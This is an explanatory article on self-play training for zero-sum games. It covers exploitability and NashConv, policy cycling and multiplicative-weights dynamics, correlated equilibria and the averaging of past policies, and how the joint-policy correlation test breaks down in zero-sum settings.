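# Policy correlation and exploitability in self-play for zero-sum games

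## Zero-sum games, self-play and exploitability

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against copies of itself. It needs a simulator of the game but no human opponents, and it has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. The drawback, described in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023), is that the opponents a program meets after training may behave very differently from the copies it trained against. Exploitability is the usual measure of how much the program could lose to a worst-case opponent. Policy correlation is a related fault, in which policies that trained together adapt to each other and score worse when paired with policies from a separate training run.

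### Policies and information sets

A two-player game is zero-sum when whatever one player wins, the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors is a small example, in which a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

A policy, which game theorists usually call a strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation the player can tell apart. In rock-paper-scissors, "always rock" is a policy, and so is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which means playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A policy that randomises in this way is a mixed policy.

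The words "can tell apart" matter because in many games the players cannot see everything. Chess and Go are games of perfect information, since both players see the whole position. Poker is a game of imperfect information, since each player holds private cards. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) also count games with simultaneous moves, such as rock-paper-scissors, as imperfect-information games.

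The reason is easier to see if the players take turns. Player 1 writes down a choice and covers it. When player 2 then chooses, the game is in one of three states, and player 2 cannot tell which, so player 2's policy must give the same probabilities in all three. These states form an information set, which is the set of all game states that a player cannot tell apart at a decision. In poker, an information set groups the deals that differ only in the opponent's private cards. In chess, every information set contains one state.

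### Equilibrium and what it guarantees

A best response is the policy that scores highest against one fixed opponent policy. The table gives the average score of each reply to three policies.

| Reply | Against always rock | Against (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | Against (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | +1/4 | 0 |
| Scissors | −1 | −1/4 | 0 |

Paper is the best response both to always playing rock and to the mix that leans towards rock, but it scores much less against the mix, where it wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Every response scores the same against a policy that plays each move a third of the time.

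A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. If both players always play rock, either would gain by switching to paper, so they are not in equilibrium. In the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each action with probability one third.

In two-player zero-sum games an equilibrium is also the best possible defence. Write u₁(π₁, π₂) for player 1's average score when player 1 uses policy π₁ and player 2 uses π₂. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, state the underlying equality:

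max over π₁ of min over π₂ of u₁(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of u₁(π₁, π₂) = v

On the left, player 1 commits to a policy and player 2 plays a best response. On the right, the order is reversed. Both expressions equal v, the value of the game, so knowing the opponent's policy in advance gives no advantage against a player whose policy is optimal. In rock-paper-scissors v is 0, but it can be far from 0 when the rules favour one player. Rudolph and colleagues computed a value of 1 for the first player in 3x3 Dark Hex, a board game with concealed moves, so the first player can always win.

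A player with an equilibrium policy averages at least v in the first seat and at least −v in the second against any opponent, so the player's overall average is at least 0 if the players alternate seats. This minimax guarantee holds only on average, so a poker player with an equilibrium policy will still lose many hands.

*Student of Games* (2021) also notes that equilibrium policies in two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable, so pairing player 1's policy from one equilibrium with player 2's from another gives another equilibrium. This matters for policy correlation because, if two training runs had both reached equilibrium, swapping their players would not lower either player's expected score. A drop in score after a swap is therefore evidence that at least one run had not reached equilibrium.

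The guarantee is purely defensive. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with equal probability only ties on average with an opponent who always plays rock, whereas always playing paper would win every round. But a player who switches to paper can lose every round to scissors. Brown and Sandholm (2019) note that in more complicated games, even tying with an equilibrium policy can be hard, so an equilibrium player does win through its opponents' mistakes. A policy could instead be trained to maximize its average score against the opponents it is expected to face, but Rudolph and colleagues point out that it may be infeasible to know who they will be.

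In a two-player game, the condition that neither player gains by changing strategy alone covers everything the opponent could do. With three or more players the guarantee weakens, because two opponents can change together. MacQueen and Wright give an example in which player 0 either relaxes or defends, while players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or one another. It is an equilibrium for player 0 to relax while the other two attack each other, and everyone scores 0. If only player 1 switched to attacking player 0, player 1 would win from player 0 but lose the same amount to player 2, whose attack would now succeed. If players 1 and 2 both switch, each gains and player 0 loses what they gain, even though player 0's own strategy hasn't changed.

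Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to illustrate a second problem. Each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be far from the rest. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many, so players who each work out an equilibrium separately will probably not end up evenly spaced. The same problem arises with only two players when the game is not zero-sum. If both score 1 for choosing the same button and 0 otherwise, a player who learned "left" in one run scores nothing with a player who learned "right" in another. Self-play can still succeed in such games, as Pluribus did when it beat elite professionals at six-player poker, but its success there lacks the same theoretical backing.

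### Exploitability and NashConv

The exploitability of one policy is how much more it loses to a best response than an equilibrium policy would. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use this definition, which for player 1 reads:

exploitability(π₁) = v − min over π₂ of u₁(π₁, π₂)

Always playing rock loses 1 per round to paper, so its exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1, the highest possible in this game. The mix (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) loses 1/4 per round to paper, so its exploitability is 1/4. Playing each move with probability 1/3 has exploitability 0.

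For a pair of policies, researchers add up what each player would gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call this sum NashConv:

NashConv(π₁, π₂) = [max over π₁′ of u₁(π₁′, π₂) − u₁(π₁, π₂)] + [max over π₂′ of u₂(π₁, π₂′) − u₂(π₁, π₂)]

The exploitability of a pair is half its NashConv. If both players always play rock, they tie, and each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 2 and exploitability is 1. If both use (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), each could gain 1/4, so NashConv is 1/2 and exploitability is 1/4. If one always plays rock and the other uses the mix, NashConv is 1 + 1/4 = 5/4 and exploitability is 5/8, the average of the two policies' own exploitabilities.

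That averaging works in every two-player zero-sum game. Since u₂ = −u₁, the two current scores in the formula cancel, leaving only the two best-response scores. The value of the game also cancels, so one can compute a pair's exploitability without first solving the game, as Timbers and colleagues show. This requires a best response for each side, which is easy to compute here but takes a full pass through the game tree in larger games.

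Papers use "exploitability" for different quantities. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) uses it for the average, while *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses it for the sum, so comparing their values without converting gives a factor-of-two error. *GARIP* (2026), for instance, reports an exploitability of 1.999 for plain self-play on rock-paper-scissors after 5,000 training steps. This figure is a NashConv, which has a maximum of 2 in this game. The average is therefore almost exactly 1, so the trained policies were about as exploitable as always playing rock.

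Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb/h (some papers write mbb/g, for "per game"). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets posted before each hand. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report in *DeepStack* that a professional aims to win at least 50 mbb/h, and that a player who folds every hand loses 750. That loss is the average of the big blind (1,000) and the small blind (500), which the two players post in turn. Exploitability is measured in the same unit, so a program with an exploitability above 750 would do better against its worst opponent by folding every hand.

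### The self-play loop

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, reduce self-play to a short loop:

1. Start with some policy, often a random one.
2. Freeze a copy of it as the opponent.
3. Train the policy until it beats the frozen copy.
4. Freeze the improved policy as the new opponent and go back to training.

When the budget runs out, the designer keeps either the last policy (the "last iterate") or a mixture of all the policies so far (the "average policy"). The choice can matter a great deal. Brown and Sandholm's poker programs rely on counterfactual regret minimisation, a form of self-play whose average policy provably converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but there is no such proof for the bare self-play loop.

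The great advantage of self-play is that the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. Training against a much weaker player teaches very little, because the learner wins whatever it does. But self-play tests each new policy only against the one just before it. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this assumes a policy that beats its immediate predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. When that assumption fails, training can cycle, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that an agent may forget how to play well against its earlier versions.

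### Past selves, known opponents and the worst opponent

People who call a self-play program strong may mean that it beats its earlier versions, that it beats every opponent anyone has tried, or that it would do well even against the opponent best able to beat it. Only the third meaning concerns exploitability, and the other two do not imply it.

Suppose policy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as with paper, rock and scissors. Training passes through B and ends at A, and the designers see that A beats its past self. Outside testers have a collection of opponents that includes B and C, and they know from earlier matches that B beats C. After A beats B, they rank the three A, B, C. They don't test A against C because C looks weakest, so they miss that C would beat A every time.

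The ranking would have been sound in a transitive game, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as one where A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Playing the missing match would fix this particular mistake, but the general problem would remain because a large game always has some policy that nobody has tried, and Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle that the testers have only partly seen.

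Such cycles also occur in games without hidden information. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies, each of which beats the next, with the last beating the first. Their proof uses the fact that Go players can exchange a lot of information through their moves before the result is settled, which leaves room for policies that win or lose depending on which policy they face. These are weak policies that no sensible player would use, so the theorem does not show that transitivity fails among good players. Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesize that cycles shrink as play gets stronger.

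Two poker programs can play each other nearly evenly while both are highly exploitable. Moravčík and colleagues report that Act1 and Slumbot, two programs from an annual computer competition, finished within 20 mbb/h of each other in head-to-head play. A search for weaknesses found lower bounds on exploitability of 4,020 mbb/h for Slumbot and 3,302 mbb/h for Act1. Both figures are several times what a player would lose by folding every hand.

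Timbers and colleagues found something similar in Leduc poker, a toy version of poker with six cards. An agent they trained with a standard reinforcement learning method lost 0.72 chips per game to a policy from an equilibrium-finding algorithm. But the agent's NashConv was 4.78, so a best response would have won about 2.39 chips per game against it. Uniformly random play has a NashConv of 4.74.

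Exploitability doesn't measure how hard a winning line of play is to find, though. A strong chess program that loses to one very clever line gets the same score as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring this difficulty, for example by how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win.

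## How self-play produces strategies that a new opponent can beat

Self-play can produce a highly exploitable program for several reasons, which need different fixes. The policies may cycle, so that the last is no less exploitable than the first. The two learners may adapt so closely to each other that a new opponent can beat them. Some positions may never come up in training. Some learning methods cannot randomise, so they cannot reach the equilibrium of a game like rock-paper-scissors.

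### Cycling

Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors take turns switching to a best response to the other's current move. Player 1 starts with rock.

| Update | Who switches | Player 1 | Player 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 2 | Rock | Paper | Player 2 |
| 2 | Player 1 | Scissors | Paper | Player 1 |
| 3 | Player 2 | Scissors | Rock | Player 2 |
| 4 | Player 1 | Paper | Rock | Player 1 |
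| 5 | Player 2 | Paper | Scissors | Player 2 |
| 6 | Player 1 | Rock | Scissors | Player 1 |

Update 7 repeats the first row. Each player's policy always has exploitability 1, the worst possible, even though every update takes the player who switches from losing (or tying, at the very start) to winning every round. Over a full cycle, each player spends two of the six updates on each move, so both players' average policies are exactly the equilibrium, which has exploitability 0.

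That result depends on the symmetry of the game. Suppose a win with rock counts double. The equilibrium becomes rock 1/4, paper 1/2, scissors 1/4, but the best response to any single move is the same as before, so the players repeat the same cycle and still play each move a third of the time. Against that average, always playing rock earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 per round, however long training goes on. A player can avoid this by responding to the opponent's average policy so far rather than only the latest one. This method, called fictitious play, dates from 1951. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) builds on the result that the players' average policies converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

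Most learning programs change their policies gradually, but taking small steps generally doesn't make the policies converge. The standard example is multiplicative weights, a rule that gives each move a probability proportional to exp(ε × the total that the move would have earned so far), where ε is the step size. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; player 1 wins 1 if the coins match, and player 2 wins 1 if they differ. At equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time.

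Let p and q be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 show heads. Heads earns player 1 an average of 2q − 1, and tails earns the negative of that. With ε = 1/2, the update multiplies player 1's odds of heads, p/(1 − p), by exp(2q − 1), and player 2's odds by exp(−(2p − 1)). Starting from p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the first four updates give:

(0.600, 0.500) → (0.600, 0.450) → (0.576, 0.401) → (0.527, 0.365) → (0.460, 0.353)

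When player 1 favours heads, player 2 shifts towards tails. Player 1 follows, but by the time p returns to one half, player 2 strongly favours tails, so p keeps falling. Player 2 then shifts back towards heads, and the swings continue. The next table shows player 1's policy at the far end of each swing, along with the average of all its policies up to that point.

| Update | Player 1's p | Exploitability | Player 1's average p | Exploitability of the average |
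|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.20 | 0.600 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.297 | 0.41 | 0.472 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 0.853 | 0.71 | 0.540 | 0.08 |
| 23 | 0.039 | 0.92 | 0.476 | 0.05 |
| 34 | 0.993 | 0.99 | 0.514 | 0.03 |
| 49 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.489 | 0.02 |

After 49 updates, player 1 shows heads in only about one of every thousand rounds, so an opponent who always shows heads would win nearly every round. But an opponent could gain little by exploiting player 1's average strategy over the same run.

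The averages approach one half because the log-odds grow more slowly than the number of updates. Each update changes player 2's log-odds by −(2p − 1), where 2p − 1 is player 1's leaning. Player 1's average leaning is therefore the total change in player 2's log-odds, with the sign reversed, divided by the number of updates. In this run, the later swings from one player's extreme to the other's each add about 1 to the size of the log-odds, but they take 4, 5, 6, 7, then 8 updates. After k swings, the log-odds are about k in size and the number of updates is about k²/2, so the average leaning is at most about 2/k, which goes to zero slowly. Player 2's average, which the table leaves out, is still 0.43 after 49 updates. If this pattern continues, both averages would stay within 0.01 of one half only after roughly 5,000 updates.

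Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that the outward movement is general. If the game has an equilibrium in which both players give every move some probability, multiplicative weights moves away from it and towards the boundary, where some moves have almost no probability. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the two players together, so one player can move closer for a while as the other moves further away. The result also holds if the players use different step sizes, shrink them over time, or replace multiplicative weights with gradient descent or another rule of the same family. In a game without such an equilibrium, play converges to the smallest set of moves that contains all the equilibria. If that set is a single move for each player, the last iterate converges to the equilibrium, so the problem arises only in games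 that require mixing.

Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, showed that the motion is also chaotic: small differences in the players' accumulated payoffs grow exponentially. Two training runs that start almost alike can therefore stop at quite different points of the cycle. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) reports that when players update on sampled moves instead of exact probabilities, play itself concentrates on pairs of deterministic strategies. In matching pennies, these pairs are about as far from the equilibrium as play can get.

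This is consistent with the textbook statement that such learners "converge to equilibrium", which refers to their average policies. For gradient descent with a fixed step size in games where each player has two moves, *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proves that the learners' average regret (how much more a player would have earned with the best single fixed move) goes to zero even as their policies move away from equilibrium. But deep reinforcement learning normally keeps the last network and discards the earlier ones, as *GARIP* points out, so the average policy that the guarantee covers is not saved.

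A small change to the rule can make the last iterate converge. Optimistic multiplicative weights counts the latest payoff twice and subtracts the one before, which amounts to anticipating how the opponent's policy will change. It reaches equilibrium, but *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can take arbitrarily long. When the equilibrium gives some move a very small probability, the policies spend many steps near the boundary, where each step brings them hardly any closer to equilibrium. For any number of training steps, there is a game with two moves per player in which the final policies are still a fixed distance from equilibrium. Regularised learning, which pulls the policy towards a reference policy, is the more common remedy in deep reinforcement learning.

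### Correlation between the two learners

The six rows of the rock-paper-scissors cycle are the six pairs of moves that do not tie. Each player uses every move a third of the time, so each record looks random on its own, but the two records are correlated. Two independent random players would tie a third of the time, while these two never tie because each update was a reply to the other player's move. MacQueen and Wright describe this as the usual source of correlation in machine learning, where the players share a training history but nobody coordinates them.

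Game theorists describe such joint play with the coarse correlated equilibrium. *Coarse correlated equilibrium is too lax* (2024) explains it with sealed envelopes. A coordinator draws a pair of moves from a distribution that both players know and gives each player their move in a sealed envelope. Each player may open the envelope and play that move, or choose a move without opening it. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither player would do better by leaving the envelope sealed.

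The six-pair distribution passes this test. A player who follows the envelopes wins three pairs and loses three, for an average of 0. A player who leaves the envelope sealed faces an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, so any fixed move also scores 0. (The test would fail if players could open the envelope first and then disobey. Someone told to play rock knows that the opponent has paper or scissors, and would gain 1/2 on average by switching to scissors.)

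When both learners in self-play have low regret, their average joint play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that after T rounds the error is the regret divided by T. So it matters a good deal whether a correlated distribution can be converted into a Nash equilibrium.

In a two-player zero-sum game, taking each player's average strategy separately turns a coarse correlated equilibrium into a Nash equilibrium. *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (MacQueen, 2023) gives a short proof. The proof starts with player 1's average score under the joint distribution, U, and the two players' separate average strategies (the marginals), s₁ and s₂.

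1. If player 1 leaves the envelope sealed and plays a, player 2's moves still arrive with frequencies s₂, so player 1 scores u₁(a, s₂). This is no improvement, so u₁(a, s₂) ≤ U for every move a.
2. The same holds for player 2, and since player 2's gain is player 1's loss, u₁(s₁, b) ≥ U for every move b.
3. Averaging the first inequality over s₁ gives u₁(s₁, s₂) ≤ U. Averaging the second over s₂ gives u₁(s₁, s₂) ≥ U. Hence u₁(s₁, s₂) = U.
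4. Putting this back into the first two steps, no move a earns player 1 more than u₁(s₁, s₂) against s₂, and no move b holds player 1 below it against s₁. Neither player can gain by changing alone, so (s₁, s₂) is a Nash equilibrium.

It also follows that U is the value of the game, so the correlation gave neither player an advantage. *Correlated optimin* (2026) proves the same for the stricter kind of correlated equilibrium, in which players may see their recommended action before deciding whether to follow it.

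If each player could gain up to ε by choosing a fixed strategy without seeing their recommendation, the first two inequalities each loosen by ε, and the NashConv of the average strategies is at most 2ε. Their exploitability is then at most ε, so showing that both learners had low regret also bounds the exploitability of their average strategies. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) extends the result to games with many steps.

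Correlation is therefore harmless in a two-player zero-sum game if the regrets are low and each player deploys its average policy, but this guarantee does not cover the last iterate. Suppose one run of the rock-paper-scissors cycle stops after update 2, when player 1 plays scissors and player 2 plays paper, and another stops after update 4, when player 1 plays paper and player 2 plays rock. Player 1 wins every round in both runs. But if the first run's player 1 faces the second run's player 2, it plays scissors against rock and loses every round. Lanctot and colleagues measured similar drops in reward in their joint-policy correlation experiments.

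With more than two players, even the average policies can fail. Step 2 of the proof used the zero-sum property to turn player 2's condition into a lower limit on player 1's score, and a small game from MacQueen and Wright shows what can happen without that property. Two players each choose a or b. If both choose a, they score 1 and 0; if both choose b, they score 0 and 1; if they differ, both lose 1. A joint distribution that picks "both a" and "both b" half the time each gives each player an average of 0.5, and neither can do better by ignoring it. But if each player takes the average policy from this distribution and randomises independently, they differ half the time and each averages −0.25. Player 1 could then raise its average to 0 by always playing a. Adding a third player who has no moves and whose score is minus the other two players' total makes this a three-player zero-sum game.

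How often this matters in practice is less clear. MacQueen and Wright show that the averages remain an equilibrium in any game that splits into separate two-player constant-sum games between pairs of players, and nearly an equilibrium in games close to that form. They trained strategies for three-player Leduc poker from different random starting points with CFR+, a fast version of counterfactual regret minimisation. In every run, no player could gain more than 0.013 by changing strategy alone, whereas earlier work had reported 0.130. A toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players invent private conventions, was much further from that form, and the strategies trained on it were highly vulnerable to new partners. The poker result is encouraging, but Leduc is tiny, and MacQueen and Wright only conjecture that the result extends to full multiplayer Texas hold 'em.

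### Averaging past policies correctly

In rock-paper-scissors, averaging two policies means averaging their probabilities. But in a game with several moves in a row, averaging the probabilities separately at each decision gives the wrong policy. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) calls this a common mistake and gives a numerical example.

Suppose player 1 reaches a position by choosing "forward" twice, and the opponent does nothing to prevent it. Policy A chooses forward with probability 0.8 each time, so it reaches the position with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Policy B chooses forward with probability 0.2 each time, so it reaches the position with probability 0.04. A player who uses A in half the games and B in the other half reaches it with probability (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34. But averaging the two policies at each decision produces a policy that chooses forward with probability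 0.5 each time, which reaches the position with probability only 0.25. The convergence theorems apply only to the first kind of mixture, where the player follows one policy for a whole game.

One correct method is to draw a past policy at random before the game begins and use it for the whole game. Rudolph and colleagues describe the average in fictitious play this way. The method is simple, but the designer has to store every past policy or a good sample of them.

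The other method builds a single policy by weighting. At each information set x, every past policy πˢ counts in proportion to ρˢ(x), the probability that the player's own moves under that policy lead to x. The opponent's moves and the cards dealt do not enter into this weight. *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2025) writes the average as:

average(x) = Σₛ ρˢ(x) πˢ(x) / Σₛ ρˢ(x)

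In the example, both policies always reach the first decision, so the probability of forward there is the plain average, 0.5. Policy A reaches the second decision with probability 0.8 and policy B with probability 0.2, so the probability of forward there is (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.68. The probability of reaching the position is now 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34, as it should be. Heinrich and colleagues use the same weighting in their version of fictitious play for sequential games, and it works as long as players never forget what they have seen and done.

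The error can be much worse than the difference between 0.25 and 0.34. Suppose that in some poker hand policy A always raises and then responds sensibly to a re-raise, while policy B always folds at once. B never faces a re-raise, so its stored probabilities for that decision may be left over from random initialisation. Plain averaging still gives them half the weight. Their correct weight is zero, because B never reaches that decision.

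A neural network can learn the weighted average from sampled games, so the weights don't have to be computed. Heinrich and colleagues sample games from the mixture of past policies, record what the player did in each situation, and train a model to imitate the record. A policy that seldom reaches a situation contributes few examples of it, so sampling applies the weights automatically. This works exactly only if the opponents in the sampled games give every action some probability. Otherwise, some situations will have no examples.

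### Situations that self-play never visits

The proof about averages assumed that each player is told how well every move would have done. A program that learns from sampled games gets feedback only on the positions it reaches, so its policy may be poor in other positions.

Self-play can produce a beatable strategy even in a game with no hidden information and no need to randomise. Suppose player 2 can open with a usual move, which leads to a draw, or an odd move, to which player 1 has one winning reply and one losing reply. Early in training, player 2 tries the odd move a few times, meets the winning reply and stops playing it, so player 1 gets no more practice at answering it. If player 1 is a neural network, training on other positions may gradually shift its answer from the winning reply to the losing one, and this change won't be visible in the training games. Those games would all still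 be draws, which is the value of the game, but player 1's exploitability would have risen from 0 to 1.

Averaging past policies does not close the gap if most of them share it. Pairing players from separate runs may also miss it, because player 2 may have abandoned the unusual move in all of them. A coverage gap differs from cycling in that the program never faces the replies that beat it, whereas a cycling program faces them repeatedly but keeps forgetting how to answer them. Trained exploiters have beaten superhuman Go programs by steering them into unusual positions, which shows that the problem also occurs in perfect-information games.

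Positions left unvisited in training are dangerous when an opponent can reach them by making moves that the training partner stopped making. If player 1's own policy never enters a line of play, no opponent can force player 1 into it, so it doesn't matter how badly player 1 would play there.

Full-width methods avoid the problem by updating every decision in the game on every pass, which is practical only in small games. Sampling methods can add random exploration, but in a large game this reaches only a tiny fraction of the positions. Rudolph and colleagues note that success in large games depends on playing well at a vast number of information sets that training never visited. A program must therefore rely on its network to generalise from similar positions, which no theorem about regret guarantees.

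### Learners that cannot randomise

Some methods, such as Q-learning, estimate the value of each action and choose the one with the highest estimate, which produces a deterministic policy. Such a policy can be optimal in chess or Go, because every perfect-information game has an optimal policy that never randomises. But in rock-paper-scissors every deterministic policy has exploitability 1, and more training cannot reduce it.

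Better value estimates would not help either. At equilibrium, every move that a player mixes between has the same value. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, and in a version where a win with rock counts double, all three moves are worth 0 against the equilibrium policy. But the equilibrium policy plays each move 1/3 of the time in the ordinary game, and plays rock 1/4, paper 1/2 and scissors 1/4 of the time in the other. The correct proportions therefore can't be worked out from these values, and a program that picks the move with the highest estimate is choosing based on noise in the estimates.

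Adding a little random exploration barely changes this. A program that plays its main move 90% of the time and a random move the other 10% plays the three moves with probabilities of about 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033. The reply that beats the main move still earns 0.9 per round on average.

A sound method can still use deterministic learners if something else mixes their strategies. Fictitious play computes a deterministic best response at each step, and the average of these responses over many steps approaches equilibrium. A deterministic learner also works well as an exploiter, because there is always a deterministic best response to a fixed opponent.

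### From symptoms to causes

Different faults can produce the same symptoms. A policy that puts nearly all its probability on one move may come from a learner that cannot randomise, or from one that can but has drifted to the boundary, as in matching pennies. A low score against a partner from another run may come from correlation between the learners, or from the two runs stopping at different points of the same cycle. The last column of the table gives a check that helps tell the faults apart.

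| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Each saved policy beats the one before but loses to some older ones | Cycling | Measure the exploitability of the last policy and of the average over the run; only the average should fall |
| Policies score well with their training partners and badly with partners from other runs | Correlation between learners, often together with cycling | Swap in each player's average policy; in a two-player zero-sum game with low regret, the drop should shrink |
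| Both learners have low regret, but their average policy is still highly exploitable | Wrong averaging | Draw one past policy per game and keep it to the end, then compare the results |
| The last policy and the average lose to the same unusual line of play | Poor coverage | Count how often the losing positions occurred in the training games |
| The policy plays one move almost every time where equilibrium requires a mixture | A learner that cannot randomise, or cycling near the boundary | See whether the method can represent a mixture, and whether earlier saved policies favoured other moves |

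## Testing for policy correlation across training runs

One way to test for correlation is to train the same program several times and then swap players between the runs. Lanctot and colleagues introduced this test as joint-policy correlation (JPC). It gave striking results in games where both players can score, but its formula does not work in zero-sum games, so the matrix of results has to be interpreted differently there.

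### The procedure

1. Train D runs that are identical except for the random seed. Each run produces one policy for player 1 and one for player 2.
2. Freeze all the policies and pair every player-1 policy with every player-2 policy, which gives D² pairings.
3. Play a batch of games for each pairing (Lanctot and colleagues played 100) and add the two players' rewards together. Write the average total in a D×D matrix, with player 1's run as the row and player 2's run as the column.
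4. Average the D entries on the diagonal, where the two policies trained together, and separately average the D² − D entries off the diagonal, where they did not.
5. Compute R = (diagonal mean − off-diagonal mean) / diagonal mean.

R is the share of reward that pairs lose on average when their members come from different runs. On one map, the mean reward was 30.44 on the diagonal (same run) and 20.03 off the diagonal (different runs), so R = (30.44 − 20.03)/30.44 = 0.342.

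### What the test found in 2017

That map is from laser tag, a game in which two players move around a small grid and fire beams of light. A player who is hit twice goes back to a starting point, and the shooter scores 1 point. Each player sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind, so players see a smaller share of larger maps. The other two games were gathering, where players collect apples, and pathfind, where both players score when both have reached their destinations.

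Lanctot and colleagues compared independent learning, in which each player treats the other as part of the environment, with Deep Cognitive Hierarchies (DCH), which trains policies at several levels. The level 0 policy plays at random, and each higher level trains against a mixture of opponents from its own level and those below.

| Game and map | Independent, same run | Independent, different runs | Reported loss | DCH, same run | DCH, different runs | Reported loss |
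|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | none |

The small3 row contains an error, because its published means give losses of 60.7% and 13.1%. Either way, independent learners lost more as the maps grew, and DCH removed most of the loss. It did this mainly by raising the scores of agents paired with partners from other training runs, which went from 5.71 to 15.90 on small4. On pathfind, however, DCH pairs scored about 17% less than independent learners, even with the partners they had trained with.

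A DCH player normally draws from its mixture of levels. When Lanctot and colleagues used only the top-level policy, the laser-tag losses were 14.7%, 27% and 11.8%. They take this as evidence that the mixture matters during play, but on the largest map the top-level policy alone lost less than the mixture. On small4, increasing the number of levels from three to five reduced the loss from 24.6% to 15.6%, but using ten levels reduced it only slightly further, to 15.0%.

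Gathering and pathfind showed almost no effect, presumably because neither game requires much coordination. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) paired policies from five seeds in all 25 combinations and similarly found that drivers from different runs did about as well together as drivers from the same run.

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) examined whether runs that differ only in their seed are too alike to be a fair test. The study used a cooperative game called Yokai and also varied details of the training code, such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule. Pairs from the same version of the code averaged 4.89 points and pairs from different versions averaged 4.85, so varying the seed alone captured nearly all of the mismatch. But the study covered only one game and one training method, which was designed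 to produce policies that work with partners they weren't trained with.

### Why the formula fails in zero-sum games

Laser tag isn't zero-sum as scored here, because a tag gives one player a point without taking one from the other. The matrix records the two players' combined points, so the 71.7% loss on small4 means that players from different training runs made far fewer tags between them than players trained together, not that one beat the other. Perhaps players trained together had learned to meet in the same places.

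If a tag also cost its target a point, the total would be zero after every game. In any zero-sum game,

u₁(π₁ⁱ, π₂ʲ) + u₂(π₁ⁱ, π₂ʲ) = 0

for player 1's policy from run i and player 2's policy from run j. Every entry in the matrix is therefore 0, both means are 0, and R is 0/0, however well or badly the policies play. Lanctot and colleagues stated the formula only for symmetric games with non-negative rewards, which rules out every zero-sum game except one where nobody ever scores. When they turned to poker, they measured NashConv instead.

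Their appendix does give a version for arbitrary rewards, which keeps a separate table for each player and computes a separate R from each. This doesn't rescue the test. Let d and o be player 1's diagonal and off-diagonal means. In a zero-sum game player 2's means are −d and −o, so

R₂ = (−d + o)/(−d) = (d − o)/d = R₁

Both players get the same "loss", although whatever one of them loses the other gains. Take the two rock-paper-scissors runs from the previous section, one of which stopped at scissors against paper and the other at paper against rock. Player 1's scores are:

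| Player 1's policy | Against run 1's player 2 (paper) | Against run 2's player 2 (rock) |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (scissors) | +1 | −1 |
| Run 2 (paper) | 0 | +1 |

Here d = 1 and o = −0.5, so R is 1.5 for both players. Player 1 did lose 1.5 points per round from the swap, but player 2 gained 1.5.

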